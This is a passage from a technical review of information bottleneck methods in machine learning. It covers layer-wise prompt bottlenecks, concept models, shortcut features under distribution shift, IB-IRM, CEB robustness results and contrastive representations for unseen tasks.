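Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, also train prompts for a frozen model, but in every layer of an image encoder. Their method, Prompted Information Bottlenecks (PIB), starts from a bottleneck objective for each layer but replaces both mutual information terms. The new compression term penalises correlations between features, and the new prediction term rewards tight, well-separated classes, which is geometric compression.

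The correlation between features can fall while their information about the input rises. Two features that copy the same random bit of the input are perfectly correlated and together carry 1 bit of information about it. If the second feature instead copies an independent random bit of the input, the correlation falls to zero and the information doubles to 2 bits. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their terms do not estimate mutual information exactly.

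PIB reached 77.33% accuracy on VTAB-1k, a group of tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, and trained only 0.35% of the parameters on average across the main experiments. Combining the two terms worked better than using either alone. A further term, which penalises any worsening of the balance between them in deeper layers, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 63.1% on tasks such as counting objects and judging distances. These results are useful for regularising prompts, but the experiments don't test a penalty on I(X;Z).

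### Penalising information in human-readable concepts

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies the regulariser to the layer of named concepts from which a network predicts the class. As described earlier, accuracy rose on birds and changed little on animals. The bird models trained their image encoder, while the animal models used fixed features from a pretrained network. The models for a third dataset, aPY, which has 32 varied classes, also used fixed pretrained features. On aPY, two simple concept models gained 5.3 to 6.3 points from a starting accuracy of just over 79%, while three stronger models changed by between −0.2 and 1.0 points.

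The penalised models also had less concept leakage, meaning extra information about the image hidden in the concept values. One standard leakage score for a simple bird model fell from 4.7 to 2.0. The main drawback was less accurate concept predictions, with accuracy falling by up to 1.3 points on animals.

Despite these gains, it is doubtful that the penalty worked by compression. If C is the concept layer and Z is the representation before it, the method aims to maximise

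I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

One version estimates I(X;C) and penalises it directly. The other uses the fact that I(X;C) cannot exceed I(Z;C), so the objective is at least

(1 − β) I(Z;C) + I(C;Y)

and maximises an approximation to this lower bound. For any β below 1, the second version therefore rewards information in the concept layer, only less strongly than at β = 0.

In the simple model examined in most detail, both regularised versions ended training with a higher I(X;C) than the model without the regulariser. The researchers suggest that the plain model compresses too much and loses useful features. If they are right, the regulariser improved accuracy in this model by preserving information. I(X;C) did fall in IntCEM, a more elaborate concept model.

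The second version was also unstable at first. It scored 60.8% on birds, compared with 70.8% for the plain model, and rose to 72.6% only when the researchers stopped one term's gradients from reaching the image encoder.

The choice of β made little difference to accuracy, which varied by at most 0.8 points on each dataset across six values from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive. On aPY, even β = 0.1 gave about 85%, compared with 79.7% for the plain model. Unlike the plain model, the regularised models also add random noise to the concept layer, and this noise may account for much of the gain. Training the same noisy model at β = 0 would test this.

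## Shifted data and new tasks: when discarding information helps or harms

Bounds on the generalisation gap assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. Under distribution shift this assumption fails, and the effect of compression depends on what the network discards. If the network discards nuisance details such as lighting, changes in lighting cannot affect its predictions. This may be part of why VIBERT did better on inference datasets from other sources and Vittle on altered images and questions. But the penalty does not distinguish features that will stay reliable from those that won't, so it can favour a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere.

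### A shortcut that costs less than the real feature

Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, and each photograph has two one-bit features. In the training data, the core feature, the animal's shape, matches the label 90% of the time, and the background, grass or sand, matches it 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label. After deployment, the background matches the label only 50% of the time.

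| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Y;Z) in bits | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1.584 | 0.829 | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Background only | 1 | 0.714 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Core only | 1 | 0.531 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Adding the core bit to the background bit increases the information about the label by 0.115 bits and I(X;Z) by 0.584 bits. The ratio is about 0.2, so at any larger β the encoder that keeps only the background has a lower loss than the one that keeps both. The core-only encoder never has the lowest loss, because it has the same I(X;Z) as the background-only encoder and predicts the training labels less well.

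The switch at 0.2 applies only when comparing these two encoders. A third encoder could record whether both features point to "cow", both point to "camel" or they disagree. It beats the other two for β between about 0.09 and 0.23. Noisy encoders can keep a fraction of the core bit. At the small β values that worked best for VIB on MNIST, the exact objective would keep both features. However, trained networks can lose label information sooner than the theory predicts.

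In this example, compression lowers accuracy only when an engineer retrains the last layer on new photographs whose backgrounds do not predict the label. When the two features disagree in training, the background is right 68% of the time, so the best classifier relies on the background even when Z contains both features. The shift therefore reduces accuracy to chance with or without compression, although the log loss differs (1.14 bits with both features and 2.20 with the background alone). After retraining, a classifier with both features can use the core instead and reach 90%, while one with only the background cannot do better than chance.

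Ordinary networks often keep both the core and the spurious features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that a simple classifier could still read the core feature from a network's representation even when the network's accuracy on the worst-affected group of images was 0%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a training method designed to protect such groups helped mostly by reweighting features in the last layer, not by learning better ones.

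Retraining the last layer has limits. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the core features only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. The example does not meet this condition, so a real network might not preserve the core bit as well. Using medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retrained classifiers remained susceptible to shortcuts.

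If the reliabilities are swapped, so that the core matches 95% of the time and the background 90%, compression discards the background, by the same arithmetic. Accuracy after the shift is 95% with or without compression, but compression lowers the log loss from 0.50 bits to 0.29.

This calculation does not depend on the amount of training data, but other kinds of compression do. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) considers description length, the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and then encode the labels using it. If a rule that also uses the core takes 1,000 extra bits to describe but saves 0.115 bits per label, it gives a shorter total description after about 8,700 examples. More data can therefore move a learner away from a simple shortcut, but still more data can favour complex cues that are also unreliable, such as the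 marks of a particular camera. In tests on coloured digits with added watermarks, the features that networks relied on changed in the predicted order.

### Joining the bottleneck to an invariance constraint

With training data from a single source, the background in the example looks like the better feature. Data from several sources can show that its link to the label varies. The background might match the label 95% of the time in one region and 85% in another, while the core matches 90% in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) relies on such differences. It divides the training data into environments and looks for a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

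*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) adds a bottleneck to invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Among the predictors that satisfy the invariance constraint and keep training error below a threshold, the method, IB-IRM, selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy. (For a deterministic representation Z with discrete values, entropy equals I(X;Z).) The goal is low error in the worst environment that could arise, including those absent from training.

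The first part of their theorem concerns classification, and it assumes the following.

1. The input is a reversible linear mixture of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious ones.
2. The label depends on which side of a plane the invariant features fall, apart from random flips with a fixed probability q below one half.
3. The invariant features are bounded, and there is a gap between the two classes.
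4. Any values of the invariant features that occur in use also occur somewhere in training, though perhaps with a different frequency.
5. In training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero.

Under these assumptions, every solution of the bottleneck problem has the lowest possible error, q, in every environment, with or without the invariance constraint. Ordinary training and IRM fail because many classifiers that give some weight to the spurious features have the same training error as the right one, but make mistakes when those features take values outside the training range. The bottleneck excludes these classifiers because using a spurious feature adds its noise to the output, which raises the entropy without reducing the error.

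In a two-bit version, the invariant bit is the label and the spurious bit copies it 90% of the time. Keeping both bits or only the invariant bit gives zero error, but the entropy is 1.47 bits with both and 1 bit with the invariant bit alone. The spurious bit alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but gives 10% error.

The second part of the theorem concerns regression, where the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features carry information about that noise. The spurious features therefore improve predictions in training, so only the invariance constraint, and not the bottleneck, excludes them. This part requires more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions, and the environments must differ enough from one another.

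| Setting | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, spurious features add nothing about the label | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Regression, spurious features add label information | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The cow-and-camel example is closer to the second row, because the background tells the network something about the label that the core does not.

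The classification result requires the fourth assumption. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without it, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because several planes can separate the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. Ordinary training is enough, however, if the training data include every combination of invariant and spurious features that occurs in use.

Their experiments replace entropy with the variance of the representation, which gives an upper bound on it. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

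| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour adds nothing about the label | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Digits, colour adds label information | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Wild animals at a new camera location | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Objects on backgrounds of new colours | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The first row supports the theorem, and the gain does not depend on how the experimenters tuned the penalties. The second row is much weaker evidence. The task has two classes, so 50.2% is about chance, and the experimenters tuned the penalties on data from the test environment. When they tuned on the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. The combined method can also fall short of its guarantee in practice. On a synthetic classification task that fits the first part of the theorem, its error was zero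 with three training environments but 43% with six, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone.

*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) showed that without the fifth assumption, IB-IRM fails if the spurious features separate the classes perfectly in training and have lower entropy than the invariant ones. In one of the paper's examples, the invariant feature takes six equally likely values, or 2.6 bits, and the spurious feature takes two in each environment. Both predict the training labels perfectly, so the bottleneck keeps the spurious one. At test time its relation to the label reverses, and every prediction is wrong.

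In simulations, the effect of the penalty depended on which features had lower entropy. When the invariant features had lower entropy, the bottleneck alone cut the error from 45–50% to 22–23%. In another task, the spurious features had lower entropy, but the invariant ones separated the classes by a much wider margin. Ordinary training had an error of 16–18%, and adding the bottleneck raised it to 50%. Deng and Jia propose changing the features that the bottleneck selected and asking a person whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the method removes those features and starts again. This works even with one environment.

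IRM's invariance constraint has a poor record on natural images. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), IRM averaged 66.9% accuracy over seven image datasets, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training. IRM did better only on coloured digits.

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) credits a 2022 method by Li and colleagues, which combines invariance with a penalty on I(X;Z), with consistent gains under shift. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses the CEB penalty, arguing that conditioning on the label suppresses details specific to one domain. Conditioning alone would not help in the cows and camels example, because the background has less superfluous information (0.286 bits) than the core feature (0.469 bits). *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026)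 instead addresses the concern that a tight bottleneck loses subtle but useful features, and tries to recover them layer by layer.

### CEB on corrupted and adversarial images

The best-known early evidence that a bottleneck helps under shift comes from CEB. Fischer and Alemi tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Strengthening the penalty by raising β from about 0.007 to 0.5 lowered the corruption error, measured relative to a baseline network, from 61.2 to 52.0. Both networks had the same added noise, so the noise alone does not explain the difference. Fischer also found that a stronger penalty raised accuracy from 91.9% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes, and from 97.1% to 97.5% on the original test set.

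Fischer and Alemi then trained 86 networks on ImageNet, with and without CEB. Although they chose β by accuracy on clean images, CEB also reduced errors on corrupted photographs and on a set of naturally misleading ones. In the comparisons they highlight, accuracy on clean images rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points, and wider networks gained more.

The results on adversarial attacks looked even stronger. On CIFAR-10, several CEB networks beat a network trained specifically to resist attacks. With one ImageNet architecture, accuracy under attack rose from 0.09% to 17.09%. These attacks follow the network's gradients, so they can fail merely because the gradients are uninformative, a problem called gradient obfuscation. Fischer argued that this did not explain the results, because attacks built using two other networks also did little damage.

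In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) concluded that earlier work had overestimated this robustness. On MNIST, restarting the attack from more random points reduced a VIB network's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a stronger set of attacks reduced ordinary networks' accuracy to zero, while the accuracy of CEB networks varied widely with the random seed and reached 15.8% at best. They call the evidence for any gain over an undefended network inconclusive. They used a smaller network than Fischer and Alemi and did not retest corrupted images, so the corruption results still stand.

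They also built a toy task in which the sign of one feature always gives the label and a second, fragile feature matches it 90% of the time. The ideal bottleneck would keep one bit and ignore the fragile feature, but the trained VIB classifier used both features. A noise-based defence can pass the standard checks for gradient obfuscation and still depend on gradient obfuscation, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) showed for another method.

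### Representations for a task nobody has chosen yet

Whether information is superfluous depends on the label being predicted. In the earlier example with eight values, the encoder that keeps only the first bit is ideal for predicting that bit but useless for predicting the second. This matters for pretrained encoders because their developers do not know all the tasks the encoders will be used for.

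Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, studied the problem in encoders trained without labels. In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered views of each image, v₁ and v₂, and trains the encoder to give them matching representations. The second view plays the part of the label. A minimal sufficient representation of v₁ therefore keeps what the views share and nothing else. For a later task T, Wang and colleagues prove that

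I(v₁;T) = I(z_min;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂)

The last term is the information about the task that is in the first view but not the second, and the minimal representation loses all of it. If the first view is a video and the second is its soundtrack, both may reveal who is speaking, but only the video shows where an object moves.

Their remedy, the reverse of a bottleneck, is to add a term that rewards information about the input, for instance by training a second network to reconstruct the image from Z. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier for each dataset. The table shows accuracy in percent for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method.

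| Test dataset | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | With reconstruction | Pretrained on ImageNet | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as pretraining | 85.8 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Textures | 29.5 | 33.7 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Flowers | 42.8 | 54.2 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Traffic signs | 92.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 96.5 |

The extra information made little difference on the original dataset but helped on the others, though much less after pretraining on the larger and more varied ImageNet. Encoders trained with labels showed a similar pattern. With another version of the term, accuracy on flowers rose from 46.1% to 53.2% after training on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself hardly changed. Weighting the extra term too heavily reduced the benefit, probably because the term also preserved noise.

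These experiments show that adding information can help, but they don't directly show that a compression penalty harms. Wang and colleagues also tested Federici and colleagues' penalty, which removes information that the views do not share. On each of seven datasets, accuracy with the penalty was within 0.6 points of accuracy with only the added noise. They conclude that contrastive encoders are already nearly minimal. But they chose the penalty's weight by accuracy on the pretraining dataset, and a stronger penalty might have done more harm.

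In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) formalise the dependence on later tasks. For any set of tasks, they define the coarsest sufficient representation, which merges two inputs only if every task gives them the same answer. Adding a task can never make this representation coarser. If an encoder has merged two inputs that a new task must separate, no classifier applied to its output can separate them.

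They tested a training term that keeps a chosen set of distinctions readable from Z. On new tasks that used those distinctions, it raised the average score by 0.17 with 1 to 16 labelled examples per category. With all the labels available, the gain was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. On unrelated tasks with images of simple shapes, the same kind of term lowered the score with few labels from 0.64 to 0.60, although the encoders trained with and without it both had perfect accuracy on their original task. Extra information therefore helps mainly when it suits the new task and labels are scarce.

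Preserving information does not guarantee good performance on new tasks either. Meng and colleagues applied a different reversible transformation to each example's representation, which loses no information, and the score on new tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.02. Undoing the transformations restored the score.

Recent proposals try to define more carefully what to keep. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) aims to retain all the semantic information that two views share and as little else as possible. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) argues that contrastive learning discards signals found in only one kind of input, such as images or text, while methods that maximise information keep too much. It still aims for a minimal sufficient representation, but defines it for a particular task. An engineer can apply the same idea by preserving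 detail in a shared encoder and adding a separate bottleneck for each task, so that information discarded for one task remains available for others.
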